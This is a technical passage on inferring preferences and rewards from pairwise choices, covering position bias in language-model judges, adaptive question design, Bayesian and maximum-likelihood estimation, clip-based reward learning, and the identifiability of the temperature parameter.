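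The standard error above assumes that the answers are independent. With language models, Buchanan and Foster ensure this by sending every query in a separate session. People remember their earlier answers, so the best an experimenter can do with them is shuffle the questions and put many others between repeats. The analysis has to allow for any dependence that remains. Liu and colleagues simulated judgements that shared some noise whenever they concerned the same prompt. When the calculation treated the judgements as independent, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 83% of the time. Grouping the judgements by prompt brought the figure back to about 95%. This grouping requires a record of which answers belong together.

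### Choosing the next pair

Tied pairs give the most information per answer, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance which pairs are tied. An adaptive design re-estimates the utilities after each answer and uses them to choose the next question. The simplest rule in Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* is to pick the question with the largest p(1 − p) at the current estimates.

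With many options, this rule can waste answers on a pair whose gap is already well known. The course also gives a better score for each candidate pair,

ln(1 + p(1 − p) · V)

where V is the variance of the current estimate of that pair's log-odds. The score measures how much one more answer would shrink the uncertainty about all the utilities together. For a pair known to be nearly tied, with a standard error of 0.2, V is 0.04 and the score is 0.01. For a pair with estimated log-odds of 3 and a standard error of 2, V is 4 and the score is 0.17. The lopsided pair is the better question here because so little is known about it.

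Another approach is to look for questions that the experimenter can't predict but the agent can answer reliably. Suppose the experimenter thinks log-odds of +3 and −3 are equally likely. The predicted chance of "A" is 50%, but the agent chooses its preferred option about 95% of the time, so one answer gives about 0.73 bits of information out of a possible 1. If the experimenter already knows that the agent is exactly indifferent, the predicted chance is also 50%, but the answer gives no information. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule of this kind to tune hearing aids. Each trial compares the previous winner with a new setting, which the system chooses so that the answer will resolve as much uncertainty as possible. The paper uses Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic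 one, and it tests the method only in simulations.

Adaptive selection can bias the estimates. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) examines Swiss scheduling, which pairs options with similar records so far, as in a chess tournament. To correct the bias, the analyst simulates the whole adaptive procedure from the fitted utilities and estimates them again from the simulated answers. Any systematic difference between the two sets of estimates reveals the bias, which the analyst can remove. In the paper's simulations, this correction brought the bias close to zero.

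With human subjects, response times can provide some of the information missing from lopsided answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose users skip nearly every product, so their choices barely reveal how much they dislike any one of them. In the model they use, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the gap in utility between the options is wider. Doubling the log-odds from 3 to 6 raises the share of "A" answers only from 95% to 99.8%, but cuts the average decision time by 45%. A language model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard, so its response time doesn't help measure the strength of its preference.

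### Choosing a fixed set

An experimenter who wants to ask every agent the same questions has to choose them beforehand. The usual criterion is D-optimality, where D stands for determinant. The information from all the questions adds up to a matrix, and the larger its determinant, the smaller the region of utilities that remains plausible.

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, all nearly tied, and we can collect 300 answers. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of answers for the three pairs, the determinant is proportional to n₁n₂ + n₁n₃ + n₂n₃. Collecting 100 answers for each pair gives 30,000. Collecting 150 for each of two pairs gives 22,500, and collecting all 300 for one pair gives zero, because the third option is never compared with the others. The even split also covers all three pairs, which form a loop, so the answers can test the product rule.

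With larger sets, a computer can build the design one pair at a time, each time adding the one that raises the determinant most. Buchanan and Foster chose their 400 pairs this way, after excluding pairs in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, instead compute a probability for each possible question and ask questions in those proportions.

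The weights p(1 − p) depend on the preferences being measured, so a fixed set of questions is optimal only for the utilities assumed in advance. Buchanan and Foster recommend asking a broad, balanced first wave of questions, then a second wave that concentrates on the pairs that were close in the first, with more repeats for each. In their own experiment, they repeated every pair equally so that the models would be comparable. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) proposes a similar compromise for training reward models, which learn to score a language model's replies from human comparisons. Its selection rule balances wide coverage against pairs with moderate differences in reward, and it outperformed other selection methods on several models and datasets.

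Nearly tied pairs are not best for every purpose. An exactly tied pair, for example, gives no information about the temperature T, because the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2 whatever T is.

### Correcting position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it is listed or how it is labelled. Liu and colleagues report that one language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first-listed response in more than 99% of judgements when shown each pair in both orders.

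Suppose the true log-odds of A over B are 0.5, and being listed first adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds.

| Order | Log-odds for the first-listed option | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.786 |
| B first | −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | 0.426 |

The preference changes sign between the two rows but the bias doesn't, so half the difference between the two log-odds gives the true preference, (1.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0.5, and half their sum gives the bias, 0.8. Buchanan and Foster apply this half-difference to every pair. Their prompts always label the first option A, so swapping the portfolios removes the effects of both position and letter. If each option kept its letter when the order changed, any bias toward a letter would remain.

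Averaging the two probabilities of choosing A gives a value too close to one half. Without any bias, P(A) would be 0.622, but the average is 0.606, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.43 instead of 0.5. The two errors don't cancel because the logistic curve is flatter further from one half, so listing A first raises P(A) by 0.163, while listing A second lowers it by 0.197.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that averaging always shrinks a preference in this way but never reverses it. An experimenter who wants to know only which option is better can therefore average the probabilities. For small gaps, Liu and colleagues find that the log-odds are multiplied by about 1 minus the square of the agent's net preference for the first of two equally good options. In the example, the agent would pick the first 69% of the time and the second 31%, a net preference of 0.38, so the factor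 is 0.86. For an agent that picks the first 90% of the time, the factor is 0.36.

Pooling the counts from equal numbers of trials in both orders is the same as averaging the probabilities. *Utility Engineering* and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* both pool counts, so wherever their models have a position bias, the pooled figures understate the strength of preference. The size of this understatement varies with the gap between the options, which can make a true Boltzmann chooser appear to break the product rule. For example, if the position bias is 2 in log-odds, and the true log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, the pooled shares are 61% for each of those pairs and 74% for A over C, whereas the product rule would require 71% for A over C.

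The half-difference is exact only if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves the corresponding result for longer lists, where each option appears once in each position and the analyst averages the logarithms of its probabilities. An older correction, in *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), multiplies the odds on the first-listed option by a constant, chosen so that both positions win equally often overall. This subtracts the same bias from the log-odds for every question, so it requires the stronger assumption that the bias is the same for all pairs.

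Some agents may not fit either assumption. For example, an agent might ignore the options 38% of the time and pick the first. It would pick the first of two identical options 69% of the time, as would an agent with an additive bias of 0.8. But for the agent that sometimes ignores the options, the half-difference gives only 0.36 when the true log-odds are 0.5. We can distinguish the two agents by asking a question with an obvious answer. If the better option has log-odds of 3 and is listed second, the agent with the additive bias still picks it 90% of the time, while the one that sometimes ignores the options picks it only 59% of the time.

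Buchanan and Foster include questions in which both options are the same portfolio, so any departure from a 50% split must come from position or label. These questions measure the size of this bias, but they don't replace swapping the options, since the bias may change when the options are different. Even with swapping, a strong bias increases the number of answers needed. With a bias of 5 in log-odds, an agent picks the first of two equal options 99.3% of the time, and measuring a preference of 0.5 in log-odds takes about 40 times as many answers as it would without the bias.

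### Faults that no analysis can repair

If A always comes first, log-odds of 1.3 for choosing A could mean a preference of 0.5 plus a bias of 0.8 toward the first option, or a preference of 1.3 and no bias. In a star design that always lists the reference option first, a bias of 0.8 makes the reference look 0.8 better than it is compared with every other option, and collecting more data in the same order will not remove the error.

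Cai and colleagues show that a loop of questions can sometimes replace swapping the order of the options. Suppose an experimenter asks about A and B, B and C, and A and C, always in alphabetical order, and the log-odds for the first-listed option are 1.3, 1.3 and 1.8. If the product rule holds, the bias toward the first-listed option must be 1.3 + 1.3 − 1.8 = 0.8. But this calculation uses up the only check on the product rule that the three questions offer, while swapping the order keeps that check available.

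Liu and colleagues warn against relabelling the preferred response as "A" in the data, because that erases which response came first. They also describe a problem that swapping the order of the responses cannot fix. Two language models from different companies each compare a response from their own company with one from the other, and both split their answers evenly. The responses may be equally good, or one may be better by 1 while its own company's model underrates it by 1 and the rival model overrates its own company's response by 1. A judge from a third company, with no response in the comparison, would show which explanation is right.

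Questions with obvious answers don't show how much more the agent values one option than the other. If an agent picks A over B in all of 100 trials, the log-odds of choosing A are probably above 3.5, but they could be 5 or 50, and the best-fitting value is infinite. A statistical penalty on large values makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends as much on the penalty as on the answers. The experimenter needs to compare both A and B with a third option whose value lies between theirs, close enough to each that the agent sometimes chooses the worse one.

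## Inferring preferences from the answers

The experimenter counts how often the agent picked each option in each pair. She then uses the Boltzmann formula to find the utility gaps that make the observed answers most probable.

### One pair

Suppose the agent answers the same question n times, independently each time, and picks A in k of them.

1. If the probability of "A" is p, the probability of this sequence of answers is p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k). Statisticians call this the likelihood of p.
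2. The logarithm of the likelihood is k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p). It peaks at the same p and is easier to differentiate.
3. The slope of the logarithm is k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = k/n.
4. The log-odds at that value of p are ln(k/(n − k)). Under the Boltzmann model, this is the estimate of d/T.

The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its standard error is 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), as in the previous section, with k/n in place of the unknown p. If the agent picks A in 73 of 100 answers, the estimate is ln(73/27) = 0.995, with a standard error of 0.225. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 0.55 to 1.44. These 100 answers are enough to show that the agent prefers A, but the gap could still be anywhere from about half of T to nearly one and a half times T.

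### Several options

With more than two options, the experimenter gives each option a single utility and multiplies the likelihoods of all the pairs. Only differences between utilities matter, so she fixes one utility at zero and measures the others in units of T. The utilities that maximize this product usually have no formula, but a computer can find them quickly.

When we fit the utilities by maximum likelihood, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This is because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an option's utility is that option's actual wins minus its predicted wins, and this derivative is zero at the maximum.

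Suppose an agent answers 100 questions on each of the three pairs formed from options A, B and C. If we fix C's utility at zero, the best fit gives B a utility of 0.82 and A a utility of 1.63.

| Pair | Observed share for the first option | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 69% |
| B over C | 73% | 69% |
| A over C | 80% | 84% |

A wins 73 + 80 = 153 times in the data, and the fitted shares predict the same total, but they don't exactly match the observed shares for any pair. The observed shares violate the product rule, so the best-fitting utilities are a compromise between them. The fit uses the answers to every question to estimate each gap. Including the 200 answers involving C reduces the standard error of the gap between A and B to 0.184, from 0.225 with the 100 direct answers alone. If the product rule is false for this agent, the smaller standard error overstates the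 precision of the estimate.

When there are many options, the experimenter can describe each one by a few features and use logistic regression to fit a weight for each feature instead of a utility for each option. In one dataset used by Li and colleagues, each participant faced between 31 and 95 sets of food items, each described by five features. Five weights then replace up to 94 utility gaps, and they can also be used to estimate the utility of sets the participant never saw. This approach further assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the features.

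### Unanimous answers

Unanimous answers make the estimate infinite, as with the 100 wins out of 100 in the previous section. If the agent picks A 20 times out of 20, the likelihood is p²⁰, which keeps rising until p reaches 1.

Twenty identical answers still put a lower bound on the gap. The one-sided 95% bound on p is the value at which such a run has a 5% probability. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.861, or log-odds of about 1.8, so the experimenter can report that d/T is probably above 1.8.

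With several options, the estimates can be finite even if one option won every comparison with another. They are finite, and unique once one utility is fixed, exactly when, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. Suppose instead that one group has beaten the other but never lost to it. Raising every utility in the winning group by the same amount makes every answer between the groups more probable and leaves the gaps within each group unchanged, so no finite estimates maximize the likelihood. If the answers include no comparisons between the two groups, every utility gap between them fits equally well.

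Suppose that, with 20 answers for each pair, A beats B 20 to 0, B beats C 12 to 8, and A beats C 19 to 1. B has never beaten A, but B has beaten C and C has beaten A, so the condition holds. The fitted utilities are 3.8 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. This result depends on a single answer. If A had won the one comparison it lost to C, it would have won all 40 of its comparisons, and its estimated utility would be infinite.

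### Adding a prior

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible gaps, chosen before seeing the answers. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood and normalizes the result to give a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each gap given the answers. A typical prior makes very large gaps improbable, so it acts as the penalty on large values mentioned in the previous section.

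The table uses normal priors centred on zero. Each entry is the most probable gap, in units of T.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 73 As out of 100 | 20 As out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 5.8 |
| No prior | 0.99 | infinite |

The prior barely affects the estimate from the mixed answers but largely determines the estimate from the unanimous ones, so an experimenter who reports 3.8 should also state her prior. The lower bound of 1.8 is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a prior.

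Bayesian updating is easiest to follow with only two candidate values of d. Suppose d is either +1 or −1, both equally likely at the start, and T is 1. The probability of "A" is 0.731 if d is +1 and 0.269 if d is −1. The ratio is e, about 2.718, so every A multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e, and every B divides them by e. After seven As and three Bs, in any order, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If the starting odds had been 9 to 1 against +1, the same answers would bring them to about 6 to 1 in favour.

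The 55 to 1 odds only compare d = +1 with d = −1, so they aren't strong evidence that the gap is 1. An indifferent agent, with d = 0, would give this sequence of ten answers with probability 0.00098, and an agent with d = +1 would give it with probability 0.00217. The answers therefore favour a gap of 1 over indifference by only 2.2 to 1. A value that the prior leaves out can never gain probability, however well it fits the answers. The odds of +1 against −1 also depend on the temperature, because each answer multiplies or divides them by exp(1/T). At T = 2, the same ten answers would give odds of only 7 to 1.

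### The utility of a clip of behaviour

So far each option has had its own utility, but in reward learning the options are often short clips of behaviour, and the experimenter wants a reward for each step to train a system to collect as much reward as possible. She therefore has to decide how to combine the step rewards into a clip's utility. The usual choice is to add them up. Knox and colleagues prefer to use regret, the clip's shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the reward the person expects after the clip to the total within it.

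| Quantity in the exponent | Formula, when each action has a certain outcome |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | total reward in the clip |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | total reward in the clip + V*(end) − V*(start) |
| Bootstrapped return | total reward in the clip + V(end) |

Here V*(start) and V*(end) are the total reward the agent would collect from the clip's first and last positions onward if it acted optimally. V(end) is the person's estimate of the reward still to come after the clip ends, and it may be wrong.

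Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In clip X, it starts 10 steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it. In clip Y, it starts 4 steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. The person understands the task, so V and V* are the same. The three quantities then lead to very different predictions at T = 1:

| Quantity | Clip X | Clip Y | Probability of choosing X |
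|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −2 − 8 + 10 = 0 | −2 − 6 + 4 = −4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 8 = −10 | −2 − 6 = −8 | 12% |

A person who judges by regret favors good decisions, and one who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the robot that is closer to the goal. Both seem reasonable readings of "which clip is better?", so the wording of the question may affect which one people use. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the interface can influence how they judge.

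Knox and colleagues compared how well summed reward and regret predict people's judgements. They taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained. On judgements not used for fitting, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer) was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the actual answer of 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret. Regret predicted the answers better but left most of the variation unexplained.

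### How the wrong quantity gives the wrong reward

Summed reward can fail even when people judge by it. Suppose the robot that loses 1 per step has 2 added to the reward of every step, so that it gains 1 instead. If the two clips in each pair have the same length, both totals rise by the same amount. The gap between them doesn't change, so no number of answers can distinguish the two reward functions. But a robot trained on the original hurries to the goal, while one trained on the altered version avoids the goal forever to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. The regret model avoids it, because changing which behaviour is best also changes the regret. They prove that unlimited answers from a person who judges by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

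Inferring preferences from summed reward also requires the agent to make mistakes. In another of their examples, a safe action earns nothing, and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Suppose a person compares single outcomes by summed reward and never errs. She prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her answers cannot show whether the robot should gamble. If she errs at a known temperature, her error rate reveals the size of the prize.

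Inference can also fail when people look ahead and the analyst assumes they don't. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions with true rewards of 0 and 0.5. In the clips the person compares, the action worth 0 ends in a position she values at +1, and the action worth 0.5 ends in one she values at −1. Adding each reward to the value of the final position gives bootstrapped returns of 1 and −0.5, so at T = 1 she picks the worse action 82% of the time. An analyst who assumes she compares only summed rewards, and who sees mostly this pair, will conclude that the worse action earns 1.5 more than the better one, when it really earns 0.5 less. If both clips ended in the same position, the position values would cancel, and she would pick the worse action only 38% of the time.

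Regret also has a weakness, because it requires the person to know how the world works. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), list false beliefs among the ways people depart from near-optimal choice. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, so she prefers clips in which the robot goes left. An analyst who assumes regret and knows that the grid has walls will infer a large reward at the left edge. An analyst who uses the bootstrapped return can instead attribute her answers to a mistaken V and still infer that the reward is at the treasure.

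Marklund and Van Roy work out which mismatches matter, assuming the analyst has unlimited answers and knows how the environment works. The table shows whether the inferred reward function matches the person's goals.

| The person judges by | Analyst assumes summed reward | Analyst assumes regret | Analyst assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
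| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The "yes" for summed reward in the top row doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues, because Marklund and Van Roy consider behaviour that continues forever, where adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour is best.

By this table, the bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes summed reward as the special case where V is zero everywhere, but it requires estimating many more numbers. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people on a grid of 25 cells. Both had the same goal, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 answers to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. That is eight times as many answers as Knox and colleagues had in their dataset, for a much smaller grid. The simulated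 people also followed the bootstrapped return exactly, so the result isn't evidence that real people do.

An experimenter can sometimes avoid choosing among the three quantities. If both clips start in the same position and run until the task ends, their starting values cancel and no reward remains after the end. If actions also have deterministic outcomes, all three quantities give the same gap between the clips. Running every clip to the end is impractical for long tasks, because people would have to watch each one in full.

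### Do people infer preferences this way?

People also infer what others like from their choices. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether these inferences match a Bayesian inversion of the Boltzmann model. They assumed the utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its parts, and used the softmax formula because many of the choices in their study had more than two options.

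Suppose every sweet has utility 1 with probability 0.6 and utility 2 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 1.40. If someone picks sweet X over sweet A, the expected utility of X rises to 1.51. If she picks X over both A and B, it rises to 1.56. If every bag she can choose from contains X, it stays at 1.40, because her choice gives no information about X.

In their first experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of sweets a person had been offered and the bag that person chose, which always contained sweet X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of the students saw bags of electric shocks instead, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate shock X.

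The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not fitted the model to the rankings. They also tried using only parts of Bayes' rule:

| Rule for ordering the cards | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian inference | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How probable the choice is if the person likes X best | −0.51 | −0.28 |
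| How surprising the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The second rule does badly because it doesn't account for other explanations of a choice. Someone who is offered only one bag is certain to take it whether or not she likes X best.

This is good evidence that the students reasoned backwards from choices to preferences, but weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular. When Jern and colleagues replaced it with a normal curve, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.90. The averages also hide differences between students. In the shock condition, a rule based on a single feature of the cards, such as the number of shocks in the chosen set, matched or beat the Bayesian model for 21 of 39 students. The researchers fitted these rules to each student separately, which gave the rules an advantage, but the students may well have used different shortcuts.

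The second experiment tested a case where an older theory gives no clear answer. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson proposed that a choice is stronger evidence that someone likes X when the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and also when the person gives up more to get it. These principles conflict if Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes a bag with only X over two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more, but he may have wanted A. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, and the participants did too. The experiment had 160 online participants, 20 for each of eight comparisons, and their average judgement matched the direction of the model's prediction in all eight.

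The third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose with noise. Seeing someone repeat a choice gives further evidence of her preferences only if she sometimes errs, because a person who always takes the best option would choose the same way every time. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choices, including some that differed only in the number of repeats. A model of an error-free chooser predicts a tie in every pair, but the participants leaned toward the noisy model's prediction in all eight.

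These experiments tested how observers interpret the choices of hypothetical people. They suggest that the Boltzmann model resembles people's theory of how others choose, but that theory could be a poor description of actual choices. Jern and colleagues also doubt that people expect noise in every choice. Few observers would expect someone to choose at random between $10 and $20.

### What response times add

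Suppose a friend immediately chooses a film over hiking, but hesitates before choosing the film over a museum. Her hesitation suggests that she prefers the museum to hiking, which we couldn't infer from her two choices alone. This example comes from *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), which extended the approach of Jern and colleagues to response times. Participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice, and used the speed of earlier choices to predict a choice between options they had not seen the person compare. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes choices as informative about the direction of a preference but not its strength, which response times reveal.

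An analyst can make the same inference with a formula. In the model that Li and colleagues use, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, the choice probabilities follow the logistic curve. Score each answer +1 for A and −1 for B, and write t₀ for the average time the agent takes to decide between two equally good options. The model then implies that

log-odds = 2 · t₀ · (average score) / (average decision time)

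This estimate stays finite when the answers are unanimous. Suppose t₀ is 3 seconds, and the agent picks A over B 20 times out of 20, taking 1 second on average. The estimated log-odds are 2 × 3 × 1/1 = 6. If it also picks A over C every time but takes 1.8 seconds on average, the estimate is 3.3. Based on the answers alone, both estimates would be infinite. The slower choices between A and C indicate that the agent prefers C to B.

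Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of food choices, from 42, 31 and 39 people. They fitted the evidence model to each person, simulated further answers, and used those answers to search for the item that person liked best. Adding decision times consistently reduced the number of wrong identifications. First subtracting the time a person needs to read the question made little difference. However, the simulated answers were generated by the model that the method assumes, and real people's answers might not fit that model.

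Li and colleagues find that when most questions are close calls, an estimate from choices alone may do better than one that also uses response times. The threshold also varies with a person's state of mind, since a cautious person waits for more evidence than a careless one and takes longer over the same gap. Gates and colleagues found that participants allowed for this when they knew whether the person they were watching was cautious or careless. An analyst has to estimate t₀ separately for each person, and ideally for each session. Lapses of attention are harder to correct for, because someone who looks away from the screen for ten seconds before choosing A will seem almost indifferent.

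## Temperature: what can be known about it and what a wrong value does

The utility gaps in the previous section are in units of the temperature T, and collecting more answers cannot determine T. Suppose a shopper has utilities of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and a temperature of 1. Her log-odds are 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for A over C. A second shopper has utilities of 6, 4 and 0 and a temperature of 2. His utility gaps are twice as large, but dividing them by 2 gives the same log-odds, so he answers every question with the same probabilities. An analyst who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell larger utility gaps with a higher temperature from smaller gaps with a lower one.

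### What the answers determine

If an agent's temperature is the same in every question, its answers determine the order of the options and the ratios between the gaps. Both shoppers rank A above B above C, and for both the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B.

For many purposes, it is enough to know rewards up to a positive factor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity about a reward function does no harm if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For example, a robot that maximises reward behaves the same way if all its rewards double. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that if people judge whole trajectories by total reward, Boltzmann comparisons with a known β determine the totals up to a shared added constant, and therefore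 determine the best policy. If β is unknown, the totals are also uncertain by a positive factor, but the best policy doesn't change.

T matters when we compare the utilities with something measured separately, such as another person's utilities. Suppose Ana's log-odds for tea over coffee are 2 and Ben's are 1. Ana may care twice as much, or Ben's temperature may be twice as high. Asking about more drinks won't settle which, because either explanation could make all of Ben's log-odds half of Ana's. It is easier to compare Ana with herself. If all her log-odds halve when she is in a hurry, and we assume her utilities haven't changed, her temperature has doubled.

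### Lotteries as a scale

An experimenter can build a scale from the agent's own best and worst options, by giving the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To place a third option X on this scale, she offers a choice between X for certain and a lottery that gives the best option with probability w and the worst option otherwise. If the agent values the lottery at its expected utility, it is worth w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0 = w, so

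log-odds of choosing the lottery = (w − u_X)/T

Suppose the agent takes the lottery 27% of the time when w is 0.5, 50% when w is 0.7 and 73% when w is 0.9. The two options have equal utility when w is 0.7, so the utility of X is 0.7. This result doesn't depend on T, because the agent chooses equally good options equally often at every temperature. The other two rates determine T. The log-odds of taking the lottery rise from −1 to 1 as w rises by 0.4, so 1/T is 2/0.4 = 5, and T is 0.2, or a fifth of the utility gap between the best option and the worst.

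This works because, as Pitis states, utilities inferred from preferences over lotteries are unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Fixing two of the utilities sets both the constant and the multiplier. Pitis also distinguishes chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes. In the lottery question, w describes the chance and T describes the noise in the choice.

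Lotteries also help with an agent that never errs, whose repeated answers to a fixed pair show only which option it prefers. If the experimenter varies w, the agent switches from X to the lottery at 0.7. She can locate the switch to within 0.01 in seven questions by halving the remaining interval with each one. Knox and colleagues note more generally that preferences between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps even without errors.

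The lottery scale can also contradict the scale inferred from noisy answers. The first shopper's noisy answers put B two thirds of the way from C up to A, so she should be indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. If she is instead indifferent when the probability of A is 0.9, either the utility gaps that determine her error rates differ from those that determine her choices between lotteries, or she misjudges the probabilities.

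Position bias shifts the point of indifference, which then depends on T. If the bias adds b to the log-odds of choosing the lottery, the answers split evenly at w = u_X − bT. With b = 0.8 and T = 0.2, the agent seems to value X at 0.54 instead of 0.7. Swapping the order of the options reveals the error.

With a lottery scale for each person, the experimenter might find that T is 0.1 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. Ben's choices are then noisier relative to the gap in value between his best and worst options. His noise may be no greater than Ana's in absolute terms, because her gap could be twice as large. Comparing absolute temperatures requires a further assumption, such as that an extra dollar is worth the same to both.

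### Questions that measure the temperature

If the experimenter knows the utility gap between two options, she can divide the log-odds of choosing the better one by that gap to get β. Suppose she tells a person to collect points and offers two options that differ by 2 points. If the person picks the better option in 92 of 100 answers, the log-odds are ln(92/8) = 2.44, so β is 1.22 per point and T is 0.82 points.

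If the gap d is so wide that the agent would almost always pick the better option at any plausible β, the answer reveals almost as little about β as an answer to a tied pair. One answer carries information d² · p(1 − p) about β, because a small change in β changes the log-odds by d times as much. With x = βd for the log-odds, this equals x² · p(1 − p)/β². For a given β, it peaks where x · tanh(x/2) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4.

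| Log-odds | Better option chosen | Answers needed for a 10% standard error on β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 228 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |

The best gap depends on the unknown β, so it makes sense to start with gaps of several sizes and then concentrate on those where the agent picks the better option about 92% of the time. Because the agent rarely picks the worse option at these gaps, a few random slips can noticeably raise the fitted temperature.

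### What a wrong temperature costs

In the previous section, seven As and three Bs gave odds of 55 to 1 that d was +1 rather than −1, at T = 1. If the analyst wrongly takes T to be 0.5, the same answers still favor +1, but the odds become e⁸, or about 2,980 to 1, which is far too confident.

The excess confidence does the most harm when the answers happen to mislead. Suppose d = +1 and d = −1 are equally common among agents, the true T is 1, and we select the agents that give six As and four Bs. The correct odds for +1 are e², or 7.4 to 1, so about 12% of these agents actually prefer B. An analyst who assumes T = 0.5 puts that share at under 2%. One who assumes T = 2 gets odds of 2.7 to 1, puts the share at 27%, and will probably ask more questions than necessary.

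A wrong temperature needn't distort the order of preference, however. If the analyst lets d take any value, seven As in ten answers give an estimate of 0.85 times T, so assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated gap. Two papers prove corresponding results for inferring rewards from an agent's policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that an analyst with the wrong β still recovers the correct ordering. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β but to no error in the discount parameter, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

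Those results assume unlimited data. With few answers, or with a prior that limits how large the utilities can be, the assumed temperature affects which utilities look plausible. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm a wrong temperature does under such conditions. A simulated person guided a robot across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. The reward function gave each of the four colours a value, and the researchers scaled these values to a fixed overall size so that rescaling the rewards couldn't compensate for a wrong β.

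To estimate β, the experimenters first gave the person four known reward functions and asked for five pieces of feedback on each. They then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward function. The feedback was a comparison, a demonstration or a decision about when to stop the robot. For comparisons, these 20 calibration answers leave a standard error of at least a third of β, even if the difference in reward between the two options is always ideal for estimating β.

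When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 gave clearly worse results than using the fitted β, which did about as well as the true β. When the person was less noisy, assuming β = 1 made the inferred values of the colours less accurate but did little harm to the robot's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a β that is too low.

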